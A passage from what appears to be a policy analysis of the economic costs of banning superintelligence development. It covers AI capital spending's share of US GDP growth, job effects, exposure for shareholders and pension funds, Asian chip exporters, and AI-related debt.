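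The losses would come sooner than the recovery. Share prices would fall within hours of a credible announcement, and companies could cancel orders within weeks. An apartment developer would still need land, permits and a loan, and lower interest rates usually take a year or more to have their full effect on spending. Some electricians would find other work quickly, but specialized chips and half-finished data centers are much harder to reuse. Even if the economy eventually recovered fully, it could have a bad year first, possibly an election year.

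Lower interest rates might not reach the borrowers who need them, either. In a financial panic, investors buy government bonds and avoid risky loans, so governments can borrow more cheaply while companies pay more. If a ban caused large losses at banks and private lenders, the apartment developer might not get a loan at any reasonable interest rate.

Companies can also redirect their spending in ways that defeat the purpose of the law. Leahy and Alfour expect that if the United States banned only new data centers, companies would spend more on improving algorithms or build abroad. They cite an estimate that training a model equivalent to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, once cost about $43,000 and now costs about $73. Spending on algorithms would keep some AI workers employed, but it could also bring superintelligence closer. A ban that also covers research, like MIRI's, would prevent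 that spending, but more workers and money would then have to shift to other uses.

### If AI shares crash first

If the crash that Roche and other investors fear came before a ban, the ban would destroy less value. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, $60 billion for its existing business and $40 billion because investors hope for much more capable AI. A ban today might wipe out the $40 billion. If a crash had already erased $30 billion of that, the ban would cost shareholders only the remaining $10 billion. The crash would also have stopped much of the construction, so fewer workers would lose their jobs because of the ban.

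The opposite prediction is that a government in a slump would protect AI companies rather than restrict them further. A dispute in November 2025 offers some evidence on this. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop", or guarantee, could make it cheaper to finance AI chips. After a public backlash, she wrote that the word had muddied her point and that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers.

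The episode shows that an open rescue of one AI company was politically embarrassing, even for an administration that wanted more data centers. It is weaker evidence of how the government would respond to a general crash. Sacks argued that the country had at least five major frontier companies, so others would replace any that failed. That reasoning doesn't work if several fail together and cause their lenders to fail too, the kind of chain reaction officials feared from the banks in 2008.

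Governments can also help an industry without calling it a bailout. Sacks said in the same statement that the administration wanted to make it easier to get permits and generate power. In October 2025, before the dispute, OpenAI asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. Measures like these attract less attention than a guarantee for one company, and a government could easily expand them in a recession.

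A rescue wouldn't necessarily rule out a ban. A government that lent money to AI companies could require them to stop working on superintelligence, and companies close to bankruptcy would have little power to refuse. But the government would then need those companies to earn enough to repay it, which would give it a financial reason to be lenient with them.

A crash might also make a ban seem unnecessary. Voters could conclude that superintelligence had been hype, even though the chips and the research would still exist. Bankrupt owners would sell their chips cheaply, so training a very large model would cost less.

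## How much of economic growth comes from AI capital spending

Economists' estimates of AI's share of US growth range from 92 percent to roughly zero. Most of the economists started from the same government data, but they disagree, mainly about which purchases to count as AI and whether to subtract imported equipment. The first premise of the too-big-to-ban argument, that AI capital spending supports a substantial part of US output, can look strong or weak depending on those choices.

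### The arithmetic

A category of spending contributes to GDP growth by its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. If AI capital spending is 5 percent of GDP and grows 20 percent in a year, it contributes 1 percentage point (5 × 0.20). But GDP counts only domestic production. If 60 percent of the extra spending goes to foreign-made chips and servers, imports subtract 0.6 points, leaving a net contribution of 0.4 points.

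When an American company installs a Taiwanese server, statisticians add its price to investment and subtract the same amount as an import. The subtraction offsets the addition and doesn't mean that imports damage the economy. Because the purchase leaves US GDP unchanged, canceling the order wouldn't directly reduce GDP.

AI spending adds to GDP growth only when it rises, so spending that stays flat at a record level contributes nothing to growth the next year. If spending worth 5 percent of GDP fell by half, the drop would subtract 2.5 percentage points from growth, or 1 point after accounting for the accompanying fall in imports.

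The popular "share of growth" figures add another complication, because total growth swings widely. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports annualized growth (the pace if it continued for a full year) of 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent in the fourth. A contribution of 0.4 percentage points would be a tenth of the second-quarter rate but double the fourth-quarter rate.

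Revisions can have the same effect. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, revises its figures as better data arrive. In February, BEA (2026) put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 1.4 percent, which it later revised to 0.2 percent. A steady 0.4-point contribution from AI spending would have jumped from 29 percent of that quarter's growth to 200 percent, even though the spending itself had not changed. In the other direction, BEA has raised its estimate of growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.5 percent in August to 2.2 percent now.

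Shares of growth can also add up to more than 100 percent before imports are subtracted. When imports subtract a lot, several components can each seem to account for most of the growth, so percentage points are a safer guide than shares.

### Estimates for 2025

The most quoted number comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Barack Obama. He calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 percent of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Without those categories, the economy would have grown at an annualized rate of 0.1 percent.

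That is correct as accounting, but it overstates the dependence on AI. Furman's categories include a lot of ordinary office technology, and he didn't subtract imports. His two figures also imply total growth below 2 percent, but the current official rates for the two quarters, 0.1 and 4 percent, average slightly more than 2, so the same technology spending would now make up a smaller share.

Furman also warned against reading the number as a forecast of an economy without AI. He reasoned that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth elsewhere in the economy might have replaced about half of the growth the boom provided.

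Lichtenberg also cites an estimate by Renaissance Macro Research that data centers had contributed more to growth in 2025 than consumer spending had, even though consumer spending is about two-thirds of GDP. A small component of GDP can add more to growth than a large one if it grows much faster. For example, a component that makes up 4 percent of GDP and grows 25 percent adds one percentage point to growth, whereas consumer spending growing 1 percent adds about 0.7 points.

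Panday and Gruenwald, writing for S&P Global, attributed 80 percent of the growth in private domestic demand in the first half of 2025 to data centers and related technology. That measure leaves out foreign trade, government and inventories, so it does not subtract the imports that offset part of this spending in GDP. They also estimated that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5 percentage points larger than if technology spending had followed its 2011–2022 trend. That is around 0.2 points of growth a year over the two and a half years since the end of 2022.

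Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also concluded that US technology investment gave demand an outsized boost in the first three quarters of 2025 but contributed less to GDP growth after they accounted for imports.

### What counts as AI

The national accounts have no category for AI, so every estimate uses other categories as a proxy. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, includes research and development alongside hardware, software and data centers. A definition this broad includes the salaries of AI researchers, which are part of the boom, but it can also include unrelated spending, such as a drug company's laboratory.

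The research group Epoch AI uses a narrower method. It extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending as a share of GDP to the present and attributes all spending above that trend to AI. It then adds data center construction and its own estimate of spending on networking equipment. This method excludes most ordinary office computers. Its weakness is that it assumes the rest of computer spending stayed on trend. The estimate is too low if companies have cut back on other computers to pay for AI, and too high if they have bought more of them for unrelated reasons.

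Estimates of AI's share of economic growth depend on which spending is counted. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), by an economist at the Dutch bank ING, examines growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. All information-processing equipment, software and data center construction together accounted for 50 percent of it, but Knightley considered that category too broad because it includes medical instruments and photocopiers. Counting only computers and software lowered the share to 44 percent, and subtracting net imports of computers and chips lowered it to 36 percent. Knightley settled on about a third because some of the remaining spending is unrelated to AI.

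Federal Reserve economists arrived at a similar share for the first quarter of 2026. They estimated that AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent growth, according to Harici's *AI boom creates analytical challenge for central banks*. Net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points. Harici's wording suggests that the 0.73 points already account for these imports, which would make AI's share about 35 percent. If they do not, AI's contribution would be 0.28 points, or 13 percent of growth.

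Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimates a higher contribution to recent U.S. growth, about 1.3 percentage points, as reported in EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

Menzie Chinn, an economist who writes the blog Econbrowser, reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). He found that the net contribution of computer and software investment to growth was close to zero through the third quarter of 2026, because imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted about as much as the investment added.

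Chinn and Knightley differ partly because they treat trade differently. Chinn compares investment with imports alone, quarter by quarter. Knightley subtracts American technology exports from imports before applying the offset. Knightley also divides the value of trade by a price index for electronic components to adjust for inflation. That index has surged, which makes the growth in imported volume look smaller.

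The two estimates are biased in opposite directions. Knightley's is too high because he counts most new software as AI. Chinn's is too low because he subtracts imported chips that end up in cars or sit in warehouses, and leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which is mostly domestic work. However, Chinn found that adding data center construction through 2025 wouldn't change the overall picture. The true accounting figure for 2026 probably lies between the two estimates, from a few tenths of a percentage point to perhaps three-quarters of a point.

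| Estimate | Period | Imports subtracted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Lichtenberg | First half of 2025 | No | 92% of GDP growth |
| Panday and Gruenwald | First half of 2025 | No | 80% of growth in private domestic demand |
| Fed economists, in Harici | First quarter of 2026 | Apparently | 0.73 points of 2.1% growth |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Yes, after deducting exports | About a third of GDP growth |
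| Chinn, in Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Yes | About zero |

The fund manager Ruchir Sharma's claim that AI accounted for 40 percent of growth in 2025 is in the middle of the published range. Like any share of growth, the figure is unstable because it depends on total growth as well as on AI's contribution.

### The third quarter of 2026

The latest official data, a first estimate published on October 29, put annualized US growth at 3.4 percent in the third quarter. Investment in information-processing equipment rose at a 37.4 percent rate, software at 9.6 percent and research and development at 7.5 percent, while housing investment fell at a 3.3 percent rate (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

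Four weeks later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of total growth to 4.3 percent, mainly because investment and consumer spending were higher than first thought. *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), a Chinese newswire report, says that all business investment, excluding housing, grew at a 16.1 percent rate, up from 12.7 percent in the first estimate, and that net exports subtracted 3.2 points from growth. Everything else must have added about 7.5 points. A third estimate is due on December 23.

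Computers, communications equipment and data centers now make up about 2.5 percent of GDP. Spending on that scale, growing at the 37.4 percent rate, would add roughly 0.9 percentage points to GDP growth before subtracting imports. If three-quarters of the increase were imported, a little over 0.2 points would remain, or about 5 percent of the quarter's growth.

The same shipments account for most of the boom in both investment and imports. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a 'haunted' housing market*, notes that the Bureau built its estimate of information-processing investment mainly from import data. Inventories added another 1.6 percentage points to growth in the first estimate, nearly half of the total. Some of that may have been imported equipment that nobody had installed yet, but the published totals don't list it separately.

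Lichtenberg also quotes economists at Goldman Sachs who think "we are passing the peak impulse from the AI boom". Spending can keep rising after that point, but each increase adds less to growth. If a government considers a ban in 2028, AI might therefore be contributing little to growth, even if companies are spending more on it than ever.

### What would have grown instead

The AI boom uses some money and workers that would otherwise have gone into other projects, which economists call crowding out. None of this accounting shows how the economy would have grown without the boom.

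Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that AI is directly crowding out other investment. Businesses in parts of the country report that they can't find construction workers, a shortage that Baker attributes to deportations as well as AI. Demand for chips has also made computers more expensive for everyone. Prices of computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1 percent rate in the third quarter, after falling for decades before the AI boom.

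AI capital spending may also affect growth through interest rates. The yield on ten-year US government bonds has risen by about a percentage point over the past year, and mortgage rates have risen slightly more. Baker reports that the usual explanation is AI borrowing but doubts it, since investors may instead expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher. Whatever the cause of the higher rates, housing construction has fallen in six of the last seven quarters.

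The mix of investment is consistent with AI spending crowding out other investment. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) reports that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers has dropped from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Adjusted for costs, nonresidential construction outside data centers and power has fallen 13 percent in a year, and factory construction has fallen 22 percent.

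That doesn't prove AI caused the decline. Knightley links part of it to the end of a federal program that subsidized chip factories, and attributes the weakness in housing to mortgage rates and the post-pandemic surge in house prices. A ban on superintelligence would not restore the factory subsidies. It might free up electricians and lower borrowing costs, but developers would build more only where a shortage of electricians or the cost of borrowing had been the main obstacle.

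In later work, Furman tried to estimate the causal effect. He used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy, which has 284 equations covering households, businesses, trade and financial markets. He entered the increase in data center spending above its 2015–2022 trend. The increase began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75 percent of it went to imports, with import shares of close to 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and about 10 percent for construction.

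In the simulation, the buildout lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points and raised GDP by about 0.3 percent over a little more than two years, which is less than 0.15 percentage points of growth a year. When Furman added the wealth effect of rising share prices, the GDP gain doubled to 0.6 percent.

The number is small mostly because of imports. If 75 percent of spending worth 1.3 percent of GDP goes abroad, about 0.3 percent of GDP is left before the model's other effects are counted. Monetary policy also matters. Furman describes an economy that was already at full employment, with inflation above the Federal Reserve's target. In those conditions the central bank raises interest rates to restrain total demand, so a large part of the AI boom replaces other spending.

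The same economist produced both the 92 percent and the 0.3 percent figures, and the two are consistent. The 92 percent is a share of six months' growth, before subtracting imports. The 0.3 percent is the cumulative effect on the size of the economy, after accounting for imports and the response of interest rates. The 0.3 percent figure is much more useful for judging what a ban would cost.

Furman's estimate depends on one model, as he stresses, and leaves out any productivity gains from using AI. Those gains seem modest so far. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity probably reflects older causes.

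Byron Gangnes, an economist at the University of Hawaiʻi, gives a larger estimate. He concluded that US growth over the past year would have been between half a percentage point and just over one point weaker without AI investment and the rise in AI share prices, according to UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026). He thought the country would probably have avoided a recession even then. His range includes spending encouraged by rising share prices, so it doesn't measure dependence on construction and equipment alone.

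### Jobs

The most visible American workers in the boom are in construction. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), or about 0.2 percent of the roughly 160 million US payroll jobs. A halt would badly hurt these workers, many of whom live near each other, but they are a small share of the national labor market.

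Not all of them would stay unemployed. Furman's estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in unemployment corresponds to about 170,000 people in a labor force of 170 million, well below Goldman's figure. The two estimates use different methods, but the gap may also arise because many data center electricians would otherwise be wiring warehouses or apartments. Baker's reports of labor shortages support this explanation.

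Timing could be a problem, because new projects start slowly. Josh Bivens, chief economist of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, is more worried than Furman about the rest of the economy. He writes in *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy* that AI spending isn't the only thing preventing a recession, but that without it unemployment would likely face detectable upward pressure. He thinks the standard remedy, government support for demand, would be adequate if AI spending suddenly reversed.

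The chips support fewer American jobs because foreign workers make most of them. Technology companies haven't hired much during the boom either. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that the consultancy Capital Economics thinks this limited hiring would cushion a pullback, because companies would have few extra workers to lay off.

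Some people also lose their jobs to AI, which complicates the politics of a ban. Knightley cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which employers named AI as a reason for 112,713 announced job cuts, 24 percent of the total. The count is a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs because blaming AI can please investors. Carollo and colleagues found only small and mixed effects on the labor market. Still, a politician who voted for a ban that ended construction jobs could tell other workers that it protected theirs. That promise would be about jobs that future systems might replace, since a ban would do little to prevent layoffs that existing models make possible.

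### If the spending stopped

Estimates of AI's share of growth measure how fast AI spending has risen, whereas a ban would remove the spending itself. Furman puts the buildout at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. If three-quarters of that money goes abroad, stopping all of it would directly reduce GDP by about 0.6 percent, and halving it would reduce GDP by 0.3 percent. For comparison, US output fell about 4 percent in the recession of 2007–09.

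Indirect losses add to the direct ones. A laid-off electrician eats out less, so a restaurant earns less too. Economists measure these effects with a multiplier, the total change in output for each dollar of initial change. With a multiplier of 1.5, the direct loss of 0.6 percent becomes a total loss of 0.9 percent. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), Chinn reasons that if the multipliers for investment and imports are about the same, an end to the boom would be "close to a wash" for GDP. He later added that both multipliers may be small for equipment, because American factories make few substitutes for the imported chips, but that construction is an exception.

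The calculation also leaves out software and research, which Americans mostly produce in the US. Panday and Gruenwald list these, along with construction and power supply, as the parts of the boom that raise US output. A ban on AI research as broad as the one MIRI proposes would reduce them, while a law aimed only at the largest training runs might leave most of them unaffected.

Most forecasters who have examined a reversal in AI spending expect growth to slow. In Furman's simulation, if the data center boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second. Neil Shearing of Capital Economics estimated that a pullback in investment would reduce US growth by about 0.3 points. His colleague Stephen Brown thinks long construction times would soften the effect, since developers have reason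 to finish projects they have started as long as demand for AI services holds up.

Oxford Economics, another consultancy, modeled a worse slump, in which AI investment and share prices fall sharply and companies unrelated to AI have to pay more to borrow. US GDP ends up 2 percent below the baseline in 2028, according to 冯 (2026) in *AI"金丝雀"拉响警报*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The contrast with Furman's result suggests that most of the danger comes from financial markets, because the investment itself can't account for a loss of that size once imports are subtracted.

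None of these exercises simulates a ban, which would differ from a market slowdown in ways that make the milder forecasts doubtful. Brown's cushion depends on developers finishing their data centers. They might do so under a law that protected inference, but a company could abandon a half-built data center planned for training much larger models. Brown lists possible restrictions on data center development as a risk to investment. A law with a fixed start date could also make many companies stop building at the same time, while a market slowdown would be more likely to spread cancellations over several quarters.

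The Federal Reserve's ability to cut interest rates in response depends on inflation. Consumer prices rose 3.8 percent in the year to October by the Fed's preferred measure, according to Brown's Axios report on the GDP revision. Weaker demand from data centers would lower some prices, especially for chips and construction labor. But if inflation stayed high for other reasons, such as expensive energy, the Fed would have less room to cut rates, a possibility Oxford Economics also raises.

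The economic cost of a ban could grow. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) presents economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the buildout will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year. If three-quarters of that still went abroad, stopping all of it would directly cost about 0.9 percent of GDP. The loss would be larger if the United States succeeded in moving chip production home to reduce its dependence on Taiwan, because more of the spending would then support American output.

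### Taiwan and South Korea

Spending on imported equipment counts toward the GDP of the countries that make it rather than American GDP. Shearing expects a pullback to affect Taiwan and South Korea more than the United States. AMRO, which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, warned in October that Asia would be the region most at risk from an AI slowdown, according to posttoday's Thai news report *อนาคตเอเชียแขวนบนเส้นด้าย แรงกระแทกหนักสุดหากกระแส AI ชะลอตัว* (2026).

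In the first 20 days of October 2026, South Korea exported $27.5 billion of chips, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Chips made up 44.7 percent of its exports in that period. The government expects record tax revenue this year, 28 percent more than in 2025, and has proposed raising its spending by 12.8 percent next year. Private consumption fell in the third quarter, so the rest of the economy may not be able to make up for a drop in chip sales.

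The Bank of Korea has estimated that Korean chip exports could be $50 billion to $100 billion below its forecast if large American technology companies slowed their AI spending next year. In its pessimistic scenario, chip prices fall 10 percent and economic growth is about 0.4 percentage points lower. This shock is mild compared with a ban, because the bank considered only slower purchases, whereas an agreement like MIRI's would also freeze chip design.

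A treaty would need the cooperation of both Taiwan and South Korea. Korean companies make much of the memory that goes with TSMC's AI chips, so inspectors couldn't track new chips reliably without access to factories in both places. Either government could refuse on economic grounds, even if the United States and China had agreed.

Refusing to join a ban might not save Taiwan and South Korea much business. If the United States and China both stopped buying chips for ever larger models, Taiwan and South Korea would lose most of those orders whether or not they signed. They would gain from staying out only if some other country wanted to keep building. That gives the United States and China a reason to bring them in early and offer compensation, perhaps guaranteed purchases of chips for inference and other permitted uses. The United States would then be paying for part of a loss that doesn't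 show up in its own GDP, because the chips are imported.

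## Who would bear the losses: shareholders, pension savers and lenders

A fall in share prices could harm the United States more than a halt in data center construction would, because Americans own most of the shares in companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, wherever the chips are made. Millions of them own those shares through a retirement plan and never chose to invest in an AI company.

### How much of the stock market is AI

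The S&P 500 weights each company by its market value, so a few very valuable companies can dominate it. AI's share of the index depends on which companies are counted. *Nvidia, Apple And Microsoft Now Represent Over 21% Of The S&P 500* (Prior, 2026) looks at just three. The ten largest companies made up a record 43 percent of the index in July, according to *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?* (Greenberg, 2026). Axios estimated AI's share at roughly 40 percent in July. In October, the market analyst Jim Bianco counted 41 AI-related companies, which together made up 48.68 percent of the index (*The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, Bianco, 2026).

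None of these figures measures how much of the companies' value comes from AI. Apple mostly sells phones, and a list of the ten largest companies includes them regardless of what they sell. Bianco uses a classification by Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan, which covers 29 companies working directly on AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. The utilities also supply homes and factories, which would remain customers if every data center closed.

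Bianco also finds that AI's share of the index exceeds the peak of every earlier boom he compares it with, except nineteenth-century railroads. But he replaced the narrower group of companies in a Bank of America chart with his own broader group, which makes the current boom look larger relative to earlier ones.

New listings have increased some index funds' exposure to AI. SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, joined the Nasdaq-100 in July, so funds that track that index had to buy its shares. Funds that track the whole US market also buy large new companies soon after they list. The S&P 500 is harder to enter because Standard & Poor's has traditionally required a company to show a profit over its last four quarters combined. Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped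 in the third quarter* (November 2026). Under that rule, if Anthropic listed, total-market funds would buy its shares well before S&P 500 funds did. Most indexes also count only the shares that the public can trade, so a company that sells a small portion of its shares adds little to these funds' exposure at first.

### How savers end up owning AI shares

An index fund buys every company in an index in proportion to its weight. Someone who puts $100 into an S&P 500 fund puts about $40 into AI companies by Axios's count, or $49 by Bianco's. The fund's manager can't leave Nvidia out, even if it looks expensive.

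Many American workers own index funds through a target-date fund, which moves from shares into bonds as retirement approaches. A typical one has about 90 percent in shares for a worker in their twenties and about half at age 65. The Pension Protection Act of 2006 encouraged employers to enroll workers automatically, and employers often use target-date funds as the default. A nurse who never chose an investment may therefore own a small stake in Nvidia. These funds also buy foreign shares, which reduces the weight of American AI companies but adds TSMC and Samsung.

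In traditional public pensions, by contrast, retirees have a right to a fixed income, and someone else bears the investment risk. The largest American public pension fund, CalPERS, covers more than two million public workers and retirees in California. It had about $556 billion in mid-2025, roughly two-fifths of it in listed shares. If two-thirds of those shares are American and AI companies make up 40 percent of the American part, CalPERS has about $59 billion in AI shares. If those AI shares fell by a third, it would lose about $20 billion, or less than 4 percent of its assets.

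If CalPERS lost money on its investments, retired Californian teachers' aides and police officers would still get the same pension checks. The cities and school districts that pay into CalPERS would have to make up the shortfall, and CalPERS spreads such losses over about 20 years. Taxpayers would bear the cost so gradually that few would connect it with a vote in Congress for a ban.

Norway is more exposed than California. Its Government Pension Fund Global, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, with about 71 percent in listed shares. If half of those shares are American, the same calculation gives a loss of about $95 billion, or $17,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. The Norwegian government aims to spend no more than about 3 percent of the fund a year over time, so it would have nearly $3 billion less to spend each year. Norwegians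 can't vote against an American politician who supports a ban, but their government could raise the loss in treaty negotiations.

### Rich households own most of the shares

The record third of US wealth that Axios mentioned is a national total and a poor guide to a typical family's holdings. According to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, the richest tenth of households held about 87 percent of all household-owned corporate shares and mutual funds in 2025. The richest 1 percent held about half, and the poorer half of the population held about 1 percent.

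These figures overstate how concentrated ownership is, because the Federal Reserve counts shares in workplace plans such as 401(k)s separately, as pension entitlements. Many middle-income families own shares only through such a plan, but many others have no plan at all. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, about 54 percent of families had a retirement account, and the median balance among those families was $87,000. Among those headed by someone aged 65 to 74, it was $200,000.

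Suppose AI shares make up 40 percent of everyone's shareholdings and fall by a third, while all other prices stay the same. An all-share portfolio would lose 13.3 percent (40 percent of one-third). The table shows what this would mean for three households. The wealthy household's $1.5 million is roughly the 2025 average for the top tenth, excluding the richest 1 percent, and does not include workplace plans.

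| Household | Amount in shares | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Median retirement saver: $87,000, of which 70% in shares | $60,900 | $8,100 |
| Median saver aged 65 to 74: $200,000, of which half in shares | $100,000 | $13,300 |
| Household in the top tenth | $1,500,000 | $200,000 |

The median saver would lose about 9 percent of their account. The S&P 500 rose about 16 percent in 2025, so the fall would undo roughly one year of gains like that. A 35-year-old would have decades to recover, while the retiree would lose a smaller percentage but may already be living on the money. Almost half of families have no retirement account and would lose little or nothing directly.

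A real crash could easily be worse. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. If AI shares fell by three-quarters, the median saver would lose about $18,300 and the wealthy household $450,000. Other shares might fall too. Bianco finds that over the past year AI companies and the rest of the index have had a slight tendency to move in opposite directions. That pattern would reduce index funds' losses, but it may not hold in a panic, when investors often sell whatever they can.

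### The wealth effect

The wealth effect changes how much people spend even if they don't sell any shares. A couple whose portfolio has doubled might replace their kitchen this year instead of waiting. If the portfolio shrinks, they put off the project and the kitchen fitter loses the work.

The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from comparing American counties whose residents owned different amounts of stock. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) found that when the national market rose, employment and pay increased more in the counties with more stock wealth. The increase showed up in businesses that serve local customers, such as restaurants, but not in factories that sell to the whole country. From this, the paper calculated that households spend an extra 3.2 cents a year for each additional dollar of stock wealth.

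Even a spending cut of about three cents per dollar of lost stock wealth adds up, because the US stock market is now so large. In January, the IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) put its value at 226 percent of annual output, compared with 132 percent in 2001. If AI shares are 40 percent of the market and fall by a third, the loss is about 30 percent of a year's GDP. Foreigners own perhaps a fifth of American shares, so Americans would lose about 24 percent of GDP. If they cut annual spending by 3.2 cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by nearly 0.8 percent of GDP, or a little over 1 percent of all consumer spending.

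That cut in spending is larger than the direct loss from stopping all data center construction and equipment purchases, which came to about 0.6 percent of GDP after subtracting imports. The top tenth of households would make most of the cuts, but the people who lost their jobs would often be waiters and builders who own no shares. The full cut would take a year or two, which would give the Federal Reserve some time to respond.

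The most useful current estimate for the gains so far comes from Furman's simulation, in which the wealth effect added roughly 0.3 percent of GDP. This estimate is smaller partly because higher interest rates offset some of the extra spending.

A fall in US share prices would affect other countries. Spending by American consumers accounts for almost 20 percent of world GDP, and share prices matter more to them than to households elsewhere (S&P Global, 2025). Foreign owners of US shares would also spend less, and the IMF expects this effect to be larger than in the past because foreigners have spent a decade buying US shares.

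### What the lenders have at stake

A shareholder who loses money usually has nobody else to repay, but a lender often does.

The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Adding chipmakers and data center operators brings the total above what the British government borrows. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reports that in October the Bank had already flagged about $450 billion of AI debt issued this year. The higher number presumably covers more kinds of borrower.

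The Bank also estimates that hyperscalers have a little over $4 trillion in debts and other commitments. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as ordinary debt. Roche's separate estimates for hyperscalers and laboratories add up to about $3 trillion. Lenders could lose much less than either total, because if a buyer gets out of a commitment to purchase chips, the chipmaker loses a sale but no bondholder goes unpaid.

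Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing quickly. Its suppliers are counting on the money, and some have borrowed to build the data centers that Anthropic will rent.

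The AI industry's investments in its own customers make it harder to tell who would bear the losses. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports higher sales, and its shares rise. If the laboratory then fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. According to *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), IMF staff reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023. The deals provided about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue.

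Some of the lenders are funds that hold ordinary people's savings. Pension funds and insurers have put more money into assets that are hard to sell quickly, including private credit, which means loans from investment funds rather than banks. They also rely on the same few asset managers, so Vamvakidis and Wu worry that many of them might have to sell at once. An insurer that can't sell its private loans will sell government bonds instead, which lowers the price of those bonds for everyone. Direct-lending funds have also promised to provide cash to their borrowers on demand. If many borrowers ask during a panic, the funds could run short and turn away other companies, so a bad loan to a data center could lead to job losses at a car parts factory.

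The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 26, 2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. The economist Wray (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the financing resembles the arrangements that collapsed in 2008, and that AI will leave only waste behind, whereas the dot-com boom left cables that people later used. The claim about waste seems too strong, since buildings and grid connections last far longer than chips.

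The largest borrowers are also much safer than the mortgage lenders of 2008. Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at Moody's Ratings, noted that the big hyperscalers entered the boom with plenty of cash, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese account of the IMF's annual meetings. Investors seem more worried about other companies. In the week of the meetings, bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, came under pressure, and two Australian data center companies postponed selling shares to the public.

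### Official estimates of a crash

The IMF has become more worried over the past year. In October 2025 its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought an AI bust was unlikely to become a systemic crisis, according to BusinessWorld's *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*. One reason was that AI-related investment had grown by less than 0.4 percent of US GDP since 2022, compared with 1.2 percent in the dot-com boom. That reason no longer holds, because Furman estimates that data center investment is now 1.3 percent of GDP above its old trend.

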